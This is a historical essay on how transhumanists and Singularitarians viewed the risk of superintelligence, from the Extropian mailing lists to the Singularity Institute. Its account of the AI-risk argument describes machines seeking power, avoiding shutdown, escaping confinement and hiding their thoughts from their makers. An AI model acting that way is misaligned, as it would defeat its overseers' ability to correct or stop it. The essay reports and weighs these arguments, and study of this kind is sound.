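# Attitudes to AI risk among transhumanists and Singularitarians

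## Who are the transhumanists and Singularitarians, and which AI risk do they disagree about?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The movement took its modern form in California in the late 1980s and grew mostly through magazines, small conferences and email lists. Singularitarians began as a faction within it. They expect the Singularity, the arrival of machines much smarter than people, and they act to bring it about or to make it go well. Some transhumanists avoid the label. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Lincoln Cannon (2016) wrote that people often mistake him for a Singularitarian when they hear him mention Moore's law with enthusiasm.

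Transhumanists and Singularitarians were arguing about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, when most AI researchers ignored it. In their dispute, "AI risk" means only the risk that superintelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity. A transhumanist may worry about job losses or AI-assisted crime and still expect superintelligence to go well.

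### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians came first. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More's principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". He later replaced "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea, with "open society". A reporter for The Observer (1995) found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City. The Institute's mailing list reached much further than its meetings. Many people first encountered transhumanist views on the list in the mid-1990s, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005).

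Optimism was part of the Extropian creed. More has since defined transhumanism as, among other things, the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of enhancement technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this wording underplays the movement's faith that the technologies will do good on balance. It argues that an inquiry that found the dangers greater would seem to break with the ideology. This objection fits the Extropians better than it fits the organisation that came next.

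Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in early 1998. The mission statement in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies. The Association was open to people of all political views, and its founders wanted to shed the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. This is Bostrom's own account, but *The Politics of Transhumanism* makes a similar distinction between a libertarian Extropy Institute and a liberal democratic Association. By 2005 the Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It is now called Humanity+ (*Timeline of transhumanism*, Timelines Wiki).

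The word "Singularitarian" is older than the Singularitarian movement. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined it in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity, which implied no commitment to act. Then in April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He named the Extropians list as its parent and repeated complaints that the parent had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The charter of this first Singularitarian forum excluded debate about ethics and about whether a future is desirable in principle. Yudkowsky called such questions entirely legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians.

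He had wanted some distance from the Extropians for a while. In a 1996 message, he advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". The message survives in a reply from the pseudonymous poster Twirlip of Greymist (1996).

In January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the word an activist meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefining a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. He also required Singularitarians to share everyone else's fate, so they could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity only if they believed it would exterminate them too. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the subject popular, returned to a looser definition,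 under which a Singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Partly because of this looser usage, it is now hard to infer from the word what a person wants done.

A note in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* dates the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July 2000. He founded it to speed up AI development but turned it toward safety after he changed his mind about the danger, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The SL4 mailing list grew up around the Institute. Its name stands for "shock level four", Yudkowsky's term for people at ease with the most extreme ideas about the future. In February 2002, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he thanked the Extropy Institute for lending the list its chat server. According to SL4's web page, the organisations on that server were unaffiliated,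 but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the SL4, Extropian and immortalist chat rooms, though nobody seems to have counted how many used more than one.

The rationalists were the last of these groups to form, gathering around the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006 and around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They share an interest in reasoning well, and mainly draw on probability theory and the psychology of bias. Members don't have to want to live forever or merge with a computer, but many are transhumanists, and the danger from superintelligence became one of the community's chief concerns. Lawfare describes a shift from early optimism about constraining AI to growing pessimism. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat all these groups, and several others, as a single bundle under the acronym TESCREAL.

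### What "the Singularity" means

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave these groups the word "singularity". SF Dictionary traces its earliest use in this sense to his January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine. A decade later, he made the full case for the idea at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped sponsor.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could arrive: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself. Once such minds drove progress, he argued, they could create even more intelligent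 minds, and on shorter timescales. He compared this break with the human past to the gap between humans and the lower animals, and thought our existing models of the world would fail after it.

Vinge's essay is gloomy for a founding text of an optimistic movement. He doubted that governments could stop the process even if they were in deadly fear of it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only lets someone else get there first. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, they would find a way out. He also distrusted rules built into the machine, because any rules strict enough to work would leave it weaker than its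 unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He called human extinction "one possibility" and thought it might not be the scariest. He had hoped that enhancing human minds would be safer, but could not convince himself that it would. The only control he thought people had left was some influence over the starting conditions, like that of a person who sets off an avalanche.

Other writers have used the word "Singularity" for quite different things. Yudkowsky described three main schools of thought in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Kurzweil and others hold that technology accelerates along smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can put dates on future inventions. Vinge emphasizes unpredictability, because nobody can work out what a mind smarter than their own will do. Yudkowsky followed the statistician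 I. J. Good in stressing feedback, in which smarter minds improve intelligence further, perhaps very quickly. The modest versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099 means making predictions beyond the point where Vinge thinks prediction fails, and assuming slower progress than Yudkowsky expected from superhuman minds.

Kurzweil also linked the Singularity to merging with machines. His 2001 definition, quoted in Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, counts the merger of biological and non-biological intelligence among the Singularity's implications. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood describes a commercial usage from Singularity University, a business-minded training organisation, where the word means little more than the kind of disruption that digital photography brought to film. Some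 speakers, Wood observes, also include a good outcome in the term's meaning, which Vinge did not do.

These differences matter because the argument for AI risk concerns a superintelligence that arrives as a separate mind, whose goals depend on how it was built. If people gradually merged with their machines instead, superintelligence would grow out of human minds and start with human goals. As late as 2004, the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* listed brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and emulating scanned brains alongside AI as routes to the Singularity.

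### The basic argument for AI risk

1. Machines may surpass people at thinking. Good gave the classic reason in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all such work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

2. The more intelligent party ends up in charge. Wood's comparison is with gorillas and dolphins, whose fate depends on what humans do. Alan Turing had reached a similar conclusion by 1951, when he wrote that we should at some stage expect the machines "to take control".

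3. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Skill at reaching an end is one thing and the choice of end another; a chess program can play brilliantly with no concern for its opponent. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, accordingly treated the benevolence of an artificial mind as a problem separate from building one, and expected its psychology to differ from ours. His *Principles* had already raised the possibility that superintelligences with no particular reason to be fond of humanity would break people up into "spare atoms".

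4. Most goals reward gaining power and avoiding shutdown. A machine that pursues a cure for cancer, or a proof of some theorem, will get further with more computers and more money, and will get nowhere if someone switches it off. Hatred plays no part in this. An essay for IEET, a think tank close to the transhumanist movement, sums up Bostrom's version: the machine may look ruthless, but only because people, perhaps unwittingly, stand between it and its objectives.

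5. Mistakes may be irreversible. Engineers normally repair faulty software after it fails. They may get no second attempt with a system that can outwit them and has a reason to resist repair. Wood's view is that once superintelligence has emerged it will probably be too late to react.

This reasoning establishes a danger but not its probability. Someone can accept every step and still think catastrophe unlikely, because engineers may learn to instil good goals, or because early, weak systems may reveal mistakes while people can still correct them. A narrower objection applies to the claim about power, which describes what most goals reward. Designers do not pick goals at random, and they might build systems with limited aims or systems that accept being switched off. The standard answer is Vinge's point that a developer who accepts such limits may lose to a competitor who does not. The IEET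 essay instead calls Bostrom's idea of risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". That may be true, but it is not evidence against any of the five steps.

### Confident, dismissive and alarmed

Transhumanist visions of the future range from "utopian figurations to catastrophist warnings", according to Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*. It helps to distinguish three attitudes to superintelligence in particular.

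Some people are confident that superintelligence will turn out well without exceptional safety measures. One argument, from a post on Singularity Weblog, is that scarce intelligence is "the source of all scarcity", so an explosion of intelligence must be an explosion of resources. This argument covers what a superintelligence could do but not what it would want, which is where the case for AI risk begins.

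Alarmed people expect catastrophe unless someone changes or stops the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky has moved to this position, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Being dismissive means treating AI risk as not worth serious discussion, whatever one expects of the technology. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky parodied this attitude through a skeptic who hears that some "crazy nerds" expect something huge, calls it "geek religion" and inquires no further. An enthusiast can be just as dismissive if he thinks the benefits are so obvious that talk of danger only gets in the way.

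Outsiders easily mistake confident transhumanists for sceptics because both dismiss warnings about AI, though for nearly opposite reasons. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued against the possibility of machine minds, and Vinge conceded that if they were right the Singularity might never come. Some transhumanists have had milder doubts, and Bostrom reported in 2005 that a number of them thought sudden, dramatic change from AI improbable. But most confident transhumanists, from the Extropians to the effective accelerationists who since 2022 have wanted AI developed as fast as possible, agree with the alarmed that superintelligence is coming. Progress in AI is therefore evidence against the sceptics' view but does little to change the minds of the confident, who predicted it. The confident disagree with the alarmed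 about what goals such a machine would have and whether people could correct it in time.

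## Why did the early movement expect superintelligence to turn out well?

On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the Extropians' mailing list about an essay he had put on the web, "Staring into the Singularity". He wanted to convey how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human mind would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after such minds exist. The essay also included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*).

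Yudkowsky called this meaning "interim" because he did not claim to know what life is for. He thought a smarter mind could work it out, so the best thing anyone could do in the meantime was to help create one. The slogan was also useful for marketing, and in another list message that month, on how to present the Singularity to newcomers, the writer valued the interim meaning as a way to "hook a meme in the mind". But Yudkowsky also had an argument for the slogan, and within three weeks other list members had made him spell it out.

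### The argument in the "Singularity-worship" thread

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, started the quarrel by complaining that the list was full of "singularity-worship" and that the Singularity had no more real support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, agreed with him and compared the Singularity to the Rapture. Forste added that even people who defined the Singularity the same way disagreed about whether it would be good.

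Yudkowsky replied on 2 December that people had to solve some problems before the Singularity but could leave others until afterwards. He put two questions in the second group: whether the Singularity was a good thing, and whether the "Powers" would be ethical. (The Powers are godlike intelligences in Vinge's fiction, and the list used the word for superintelligences.) He wrote that people needed only short answers for now, and his were "Almost certainly" and "of course".

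That satisfied no one, and he gave his reasons in a second message that evening and a longer one the next day.

1. Goals need reasons. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If there is already a tissue at hand, the trip is pointless, so a mind benefits from being able to question its goals.

2. In humans the chain of reasons ends in drives that evolution installed or in values from childhood that nobody has examined. Evolution produced its drives without any justification at all.

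3. A much smarter mind would question all its goals as a matter of course. It would then form the idea of a goal that justifies itself and needs no further goal behind it. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the thing that explains everything else and needs no explanation.

4. Such a goal would be the same for every mind. Even if it turned out to be an experience such as pleasure, whatever justified one person's pleasure would justify everyone's.

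5. Once the mind found this goal it would adopt it in place of the goals its makers had built in. Until then it would have good reason to keep looking.

6. Human lives have objective meaning, so a mind that knew the truth would protect them.

He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

Yudkowsky had posted a cruder version on 22 November, using "morality" for the instincts that evolution gave people, such as self-righteousness, and "ethics" for what a mind could deduce. He thought the Powers would discard morality, including the instinct to survive, and agree so completely on ethics that they would never argue. If human life had any true meaning, they would "upload (and upgrade) us", copying people's minds into computers and improving them. He thought people who feared the Powers were projecting their own evolved paranoia onto them. He had a point, since a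 machine need not inherit human rivalry or spite, but the basic argument for AI risk does not depend on either.

His confidence also came with a condition. If human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he wrote, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms". On these terms the Singularity could hardly go wrong, because the Powers would look after people if they mattered, and their deaths would be no ethical loss if they didn't. Anyone on the list who was reassured that the Powers would look after people was also accepting, perhaps without noticing, a definition of success that allowed for human extinction.

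Yudkowsky also took this argument as "a very good reason not to screw around with Laws of Robotics", the built-in rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. If a machine will find the right goal by itself, a rule that holds it to some other goal can only get in the way. In 1998 he added that the symbols in an imposed goal can drift, so a machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. A machine that held its goals only for logical reasons would stop working if its logic failed, which he considered safer. He therefore advised programmers never to lie to an AI and to control it only by truthful argument, which ruled out most other safety measures.

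### Where the argument fails

Several list members attacked the idea of a self-justifying goal. Forste held that the term was empty because justification relates two different things, and if anything can justify itself, everything can. Yudkowsky replied that nobody thinks "self-referential" is an empty term, since only some sentences refer to themselves. His example of something self-justifying was the reason why anything exists. John K Clark (1996) asked which goal this was and how it could justify anything, let alone itself. He also asked whether wanting a cookie simply because he wanted one would mean he had found the meaning of life.

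Yudkowsky then tried to show what he meant with the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Ordinary rules of inference seem to prove from this sentence that Santa Claus exists, a problem logicians call Curry's paradox. Clark replied, roughly as a logician would, that the same trick proves Santa Claus does not exist, so it shows only that the system of logic is inconsistent. Yudkowsky said he had only been giving the term a meaning, and told Clark to bring his other philosophical questions back in six months.

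In a February 1997 message that Clark (1997) quoted and answered in *The Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky still saw hope for the Meaning of Life but now wrote of "engineering" it. He explained that the universe and conscious experience plainly exist, but for objective ethics "I have nothing to point to". Clark took this to mean that ethics are what people say they are, a human invention and the most important one. Yudkowsky had not gone that far, but he had conceded a lot, because if someone has to engineer a goal, we can't expect every sufficiently clever machine to discover it.

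Even if objective moral truths exist, as many philosophers believe, the machine would still have to care about them. The tissue example supports much less than Yudkowsky needed. The person gives up the trip across the room because she still wants to stop the itch. She questions one goal to serve a further one, which gives her no reason to discard the last goal in the chain. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could review its plans every second and still keep that goal.

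Yudkowsky partly saw this, and admitted in his second message of 2 December that he could not disprove the existence of Powers unbound by ethics. He wrote that whether the new goal would win depended on how far the Power could redesign itself and how its "pleasure centers" fitted into its thinking. Those are matters of engineering, which the programmers might get wrong. As evidence that a higher goal can override a built-in one, he pointed out that some people enter nunneries and give up having children. But people have an evolved interest in right and wrong and in what others think of them, and a machine might have neither.

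Nick Bostrom worked through the same problem in January 1997 in *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom 1997). He imagined an "autopotent" machine, one with complete knowledge of its own workings and complete power to change them. If its makers rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would rewire itself to feel the pleasure and forget the physics. But if its final goal were to solve the problem, it would leave that goal alone, since neither feeling pleased nor falsely believing it had succeeded would solve anything. So the power to rewrite itself does not make a machine ethical, and may make it keep whatever external goal it started with. Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, made a similar point in July 1998. He thought greater intelligence might lead creatures to unify their scattered preferences, but wrote that otherwise it "doesn't change one's primary purposes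 much at all".

The argument's other gap is its assumption that the objective goal would favour people. Damien R. Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, made the strongest criticism in the thread. He asked to whom a life was valuable. His own was worth nearly everything to him and a stranger's rather less, and "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me". On 9 December he pointed out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning of Life was, yet assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical. He answered the remark about spare atoms with "I care." Yudkowsky had written that his belief in the meaning of human lives was "not all faith, but the rest is unpublished". Another member, Hara Ra, observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the discussion into theology.

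That September, Bostrom had already shown on the list how the same premise could lead to the opposite conclusion. He gave three ways in which the first superhuman AI might turn out bad: a programming accident, a bad group of makers, and "moral convergence". By the last he meant that highly intelligent beings might come to value the same things because values are in some sense objective, and might see that annihilating humans is for the best. He asked in brackets whether people should then let it happen. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out. It uses "ethical" to mean "acting on the true goal" for most of its length, then switches to "kind to humans" in the conclusion.

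By September 1998, Yudkowsky had moved close to Sullivan's view. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that "this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He now found his old picture of the future "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". But these doubts barely changed what he wanted done. He wrote that he could vary the odds of the different outcomes from 0% to 90% and his dedication to the Singularity would stay about the same.

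Yudkowsky said as much to a wider audience that year, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay and thirteen did. Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and that he would side with it in a conflict with humanity. He said he was assuming that moral questions have true answers, and conceded that if morality instead depends on the observer, he could be suicidally wrong. Bostrom, also commenting, called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and choose some worthy goal. He could imagine a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine anyone choosing to build one. He thought a superintelligence would have unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake, so a good outcome depended on the programmers' care rather than the machine's wisdom.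 This view was more reassuring than his message of 1996.

### What Yudkowsky asked of followers

Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and 2000 for people who already agreed with him. He wanted them to help create a "seed AI", a program that begins less intelligent than a human and keeps redesigning itself until it "can decide what to do next". The target was 2010, and preferably 2005. These dates were his guess at how soon the AI had to be built to arrive before nanotechnology, not when he thought it was most likely to be built. He expected nanotechnology, which is manufacturing at the scale of molecules, to produce weapons capable of sterilising the Earth. He defined failure as the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System, and wrote that a war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

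Yudkowsky's plan gave his followers several jobs. Programmers would write the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would build an industry on it, beginning with dull and profitable tools for finding bugs, and a nonprofit institute would raise money from Silicon Valley millionaires. Others would spread the idea, in full to internet tycoons and programmers and in a milder form to science-fiction fans. In the easiest scenario, hardly anyone else would hear of it, politicians would not interfere, and the owners of supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. Yudkowsky doubted that this was possible, because someone else would spread the idea anyway. He told his readers to be ready to fight regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and mentioned Australia and, if necessary, China as places to move the open-source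 work.

*The Singularitarian Principles* mainly described how people in the movement should think, rather than setting out a plan. Under "Nonsuppression", Yudkowsky asked them not to campaign against the development of any technology, even one they believed would destroy the world. He followed this principle himself, opposing a ban on nanotechnology even though he expected it to lead to a very short planetwide war. He reasoned that for every transhumanist who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another with the opposite view, and that both would lose if they sabotaged each other. He also argued that a law against nanotechnology would draw politicians' attention to AI and leave nanotechnology research to rogue states and terrorists. Max More later expressed a more measured version of this distrust of bans in his proactionary principle.

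Yudkowsky was against waiting, too. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and "at least intelligence can have conscience". Delay would also mean that many people then alive would die of old age. He noted that all four of his grandparents were living and that he wanted to keep them. Even if everyone somehow knew that superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he thought people might still be able to share this "Shiva-Singularity" as a goal, because dying while creating something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

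This case for speed compares risks, so it does not need the full argument of 1996. Someone with no view about objective ethics could accept it if nanotechnological war looked likely enough and soon enough. But it does require a superintelligence to be safer than the weapons, and "can have conscience" supports that much less strongly than "will be ethical". He recognized this in the *Principles*, where he wrote, "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He now called that "probably true", and he marked as "unknown" whether such ethics would look like kindness or love. He fully repudiated the argument later.

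### Confidence without objective ethics

Others on the list had more ordinary reasons to be calm. In August 1996 Hanson argued that law and force would deter a harmful AI as they deter harmful people. In the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps all its kin. Bostrom replied that this would work against a machine somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human, but that the list was discussing machines a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine might steer a whole society by subtle suggestions while seeming perfectly decent. He thought that if only one such machine existed and it was malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

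Hanson granted that a single "mean super-AI" far ahead of everyone else would have the world at its mercy. He did not expect one, because rival machines would be nearly as good and could police one another. Bostrom replied the next day that a machine that could redesign itself might pull away before anyone realised the contest had begun. If progress were slower, the rivals would probably descend from the first machine and share its values, which would make them bad at policing it. The two men disagreed about how fast a leading AI would pull ahead and whether its competitors would be independent of it, rather than about ethics.

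In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) expected self-interest to restrain a superintelligence. He suggested that it would have many projects and that destroying civilisation would spoil most of them, because cooperating with people would be useful. He compared this to the way a taste for blood in humans usually gives way to desires for sex, money and other things. "Perhaps I'm being an ostrich about this", he added, and asked for counterarguments. The obvious one is that cooperation benefits the machine only while people have something to offer, and they may not once it can do everything better and more cheaply. Another member, Lyle Burkhead, argued that a business is already a kind of machine more intelligent than he was, and said he did not feel threatened by it.

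Two contributors to Hanson's symposium gave reasons of a different sort. Max More expected a surge of progress rather than a sudden leap, because even a fast-thinking superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of people and companies. He also looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, which gave him less reason to picture the machines as a separate party with its own interests. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate people. He observed that humans and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and suggested that machines might likewise take over some niche that people hardly use.

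### Those who foresaw danger or displacement

David Musick (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, also compared humans to bacteria, but the comparison worried him. People building a house, he noted, give no thought to the bacteria in the soil. He argued that to a sufficiently advanced machine, human bodies would look like a shocking waste of matter and energy for the little thinking they produce, and so would the sun. Machines devoted to reducing waste, an Extropian goal, would take both apart. He ended, "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect". His remedy, also Extropian, was for people to make themselves more intelligent quickly enough to keep up. Musick posted this on the same day that Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity".

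Dan Clemmensen had come even closer to the modern case for alarm that September. He thought Bostrom's "decades" far too slow. An AI that could improve itself, he argued, would need only weeks to destroy humanity if it wanted to, and was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect" unless actively preserving humanity was one of its goals. He hoped it would develop that goal, and was still trying to work out what transhumanists could do to make that happen. Peter McCluskey found the prospect energising because, he wrote, the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and a future of hostile ones. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would react by freezing, or by asking politicians to make sure it never happened.

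Some of the starkest warnings came from people who wanted the machines built. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines threaten our existence, because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. He still urged building them, because he thought a culture had little choice if it was to last. In time, he argued, a deadly virus would evolve, an asteroid would strike or the sun would expand, and a larger and more competent culture would have a better chance of coping. The culture might survive without its human members, which Moravec could accept because he saw the machines as humanity's children. His position is an early form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

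Hugo de Garis, who spent much of the 1990s in Japan trying to build artificial brains, expected machines of godlike intelligence, which he called "artilects". He predicted that billions would die in a war between "Cosmists", who wanted to build them, and "Terrans", who did not. The prospect frightened him, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists. The worry was much older. Muehlhauser (2012) began his timeline of the idea with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 recommended giving up machine technology altogether.

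Moravec and de Garis do not fit neatly among the confident or the alarmed. They forecast much the same thing as Musick but differed over whether it was worth the sacrifice. Yudkowsky's view in 1998 was close to theirs, except that he thought humanity might well survive. So when people in the early movement expected the Singularity to turn out "well", they did not necessarily mean well for humanity. The science-fiction writer David Brin raised a gentler version of the problem in Hanson's symposium, asking whether people could design their successors to think of themselves as human, or would become obsolete.

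Several of the symposium's contributors also objected to the idea, a theme of Yudkowsky's essay, that nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out that if this were true, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not foresee the effects of anything they did. Hanson thought the idea had stopped many clever people from thinking further, and borrowed Sandberg's comparison to the way believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". This was a serious handicap for a movement that had to decide whether superintelligence was safe, because it let people treat that question as one that only the Powers could answer.

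Yudkowsky wrote a great deal on the mailing list, so its archive probably makes his kind of confidence look more common than it was. In January 1999, in a thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!", Chris Wolcomb sorted people who knew about the Singularity into four camps by whether they thought it was inevitable and whether they wanted it. Sandberg asked where people like him belonged, who did not believe it was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it.

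## What turned part of the movement from confidence to alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 to build a superintelligence. The following year Yudkowsky announced that the Institute had become a tax-exempt charity. In the notice, which the nanotechnology group Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass people.

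The founders wanted a benevolent superintelligence from early on, but they came to think it would be harder to make. On the tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. From 2007 the stated purpose referred to "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and from 2010 it also included improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. By 2013 the aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, whoever created it, and the Institute would build one itself only "as necessary". Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the focus on risk to 2005, but no single year fits the record well.

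### A fallback for a meaningless universe

*That Tiny Note of Discord* gives Yudkowsky's own account of how "Friendly" got into the plan. In 2000 he still thought, as he had argued in 1996, that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. On his premises this preference didn't matter, since no action is right in a meaningless universe, but people who held it would have a reason to oppose his project. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning.

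So he set out to design a backup morality, for use only if superintelligences did not derive their goals from pure logic. He thought he was fixing a minor gap. But to specify a morality in code, he had to work out what a program would actually do, and he could no longer leave the hard part to the machine's sense of what was right. The contingency plan let him keep his old belief while he built its replacement, and a LessWrong summary of his essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* calls it a "line of retreat".

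His strategy changed in the same year, but the reasons he gave were the founding of the Institute and new ideas about how to build AI, not safety. By September he had marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete. According to a note at its head, a private research team would now design the AI, and the open-source industry might be unnecessary.

### What "Creating Friendly AI" conceded and what it still assumed

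The backup morality grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length design that the Institute published in June 2001. In it Yudkowsky accepted most of the modern case for alarm. He wrote that "simply, the future of humanity" was at stake, and that most kinds of unfriendly AI would drive intelligent life on Earth extinct. He told designers to prepare for an AI that goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has nanotechnology and so doesn't need to bargain with anyone, and can hide its thoughts from its makers. They should also assume that they had made fundamental philosophical errors and that nobody could shut the AI down. He made these assumptions as a precaution, as an engineer designs a bridge for more traffic than anyone expects, but he also thought the rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

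He had also given up the idea that a machine would acquire good goals just by being clever. To readers who feared that AIs would serve their own goals, he replied, "What goals?" An AI would want what its design led it to want. He divided the designers' task into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what friendliness is) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous could manage the learning. Alarmed people still see the problem in a similar way. They think a superintelligence might understand human values perfectly well and have no interest in them.

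Yet the document's tone is not alarmed. Yudkowsky hoped people would look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". He expected even a reckless project to need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for friendliness as for the rest of the AI, so a rival who skipped it would gain little. He allowed one exception. If computers became powerful enough for people to produce AI by brute-force evolution, skipping friendliness would give a rival an advantage, and humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred".

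He also still expected the AI to make up for its programmers' faults. If they passed on a mistaken belief, the AI would test and correct it as it matured. That is reasonable for beliefs about facts, but an AI can judge a goal mistaken only by some further standard, which the programmers also have to supply. Part of the hope of 1996 survived, on the condition that the programmers get the structure right.

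He was not worried about giving such a machine power either, because he still thought the urge to abuse power came from human evolution. He therefore thought a Friendly AI should race "at maximum speed" to superintelligence. He expected it to become something like an operating system for the solar system, one that made it physically impossible to harm another person without their consent. Everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

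Yudkowsky's politics had hardly changed. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had urged humanity in *Wired* magazine to relinquish the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. Yudkowsky answered that there was no "we" that could do this. Computers would keep improving and bring AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he would believe in a worldwide halt to computing. He rejected regulation because he expected legislators to choose rules that sounded unbreakable, such as Asimov's laws, and because he thought no court could verify that an AI was Friendly.

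These are serious objections, and the one about verification still troubles people who draft AI laws. His alternative was weaker. He trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that they would be the most likely to handle friendliness well. But someone can be very good at making a system powerful and care little about restraining it. He later described having to talk one such builder out of believing that the right "fitness metric", a score for selecting among evolving programs, would be enough.

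### How technophilia hid the risk

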